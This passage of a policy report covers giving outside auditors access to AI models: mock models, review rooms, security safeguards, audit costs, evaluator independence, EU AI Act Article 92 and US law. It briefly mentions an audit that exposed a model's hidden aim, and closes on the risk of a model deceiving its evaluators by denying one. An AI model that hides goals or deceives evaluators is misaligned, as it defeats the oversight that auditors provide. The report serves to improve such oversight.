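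A mock model can be a small open model with the same interface as the real one. The auditor uses it to write and debug the tests, and the developer inspects the finished code before running it on the real model. This works well for a test with a fixed plan, such as training a probe for a named concept, but poorly for open-ended investigation, such as the search through almost 200 features that exposed Claude 3.5 Haiku's hidden aim. Such a search could take weeks if the developer had to approve every step.

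An on-site room works best for material that people read, such as training records and incident reports. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries routinely use review rooms, escorts and staff screening. Technical limits can't stop auditors from remembering what they read, so developers also rely on confidentiality agreements. Hurel and colleagues add restrictions on using what an evaluator learns to build a competing model.

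Whatever the arrangement, the RUSI study also recommends passwords that expire automatically, accounts limited to what each test requires, closed environments for fine-tuning, and secure chips that protect the weights while the model runs. Charnock and colleagues caution that secure enclaves and similar tools are not yet efficient enough for very large computations, and enclaves require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

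Some of these protections can weaken the audit. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers log evaluators' sessions and review the pattern of their queries. That would help catch a thief, but it would also show a dishonest developer what the auditor is looking for. An auditor who doubts the developer's honesty would want a trusted third party to keep the logs and open them only after a suspected breach.

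### Cost and independence

The other main obstacle to deeper access is staff time. To save it, Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies adopt a standard set of terms instead of negotiating each audit, and appoint one person to coordinate it. Money is a smaller obstacle for the largest developers. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building capacity for such evaluations. Their combined $400 million a year would pay for 100 very demanding audits at $4 million a year each, a figure in line with Brundage and colleagues' rough estimate.

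It is less clear who should pay for independent evaluation, and Anthropic acknowledges that no settled system for funding it exists. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the equipment. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so whether it meets the AI Evaluator Forum's condition on other business depends on how much of that work involves Anthropic's products. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's part in the programme looks a lot like contract work.

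The forum's own independence standard, AEF-1, has also drawn criticism. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that its employment check misses people who recently left an AI company, once consulted for one, or have a job offer from one. The standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company under review but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard cannot prevent a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation, since an evaluator who writes a harsh report may not be invited back.

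That pressure exists even if everyone is honest, and it grows with the depth of access. An auditor who uses an ordinary customer account can publish a damaging result and keep testing the next day, while an embedded evaluator depends on the company for a desk, a laptop and permission to return. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This makes sense for a security hole, but a long delay would leave the public uninformed while the model is in use. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

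### What the law provides

A legal right of access would make auditors less dependent on a developer's goodwill. In the European Union, the strongest such right belongs to the European Commission. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model if the information it has requested is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the law, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through an interface or other suitable technical means, including source code, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse.

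An outside expert can use this power only if the Commission appoints them. Article 92 does not mention activations, gradients or weights. Its reference to other technical means seems broad enough to include them, but the Commission would have to justify the request.

The Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily, covers access for evaluators the developer chooses. Hurel and colleagues report that signatories promise independent evaluators sufficient access, information, time and resources, including internal components and versions without safeguards "where appropriate". The Code is more specific about a developer's own evaluators. Apollo Research says adequate access for them includes the chain of thought and, as appropriate, activations, gradients and the scores behind token probabilities. Apollo Research and AVERI want official guidelines to specify what outsiders should get.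 They would include activations and steering in the state of the art. Four months earlier, Charnock and colleagues had matched that standard to grey-box access, though they expected the standards to change.

American law gives outside auditors less access. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and how far third parties took part in their assessments, but it does not entitle an auditor to examine a model. Apollo Research and AVERI suggest using the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act to set evaluation standards for AI that the government buys for high-stakes uses, though a developer could avoid these by not selling to the government. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge lets each company decide how much access to give. Anthropic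 and OpenAI both cite the accord as part of the background to their programmes.

Neither Article 92 nor these parts of the Code treat a model's own explanation as proof. They do not forbid auditors from using one, and the Code lists the chain of thought among the things evaluators should be able to read. But the Code requires signatories to test models in ways that minimise the risk of the model deceiving its evaluators. A developer that relied on its model's denial of a hidden aim would have to explain why the denial could not itself be deceptive.
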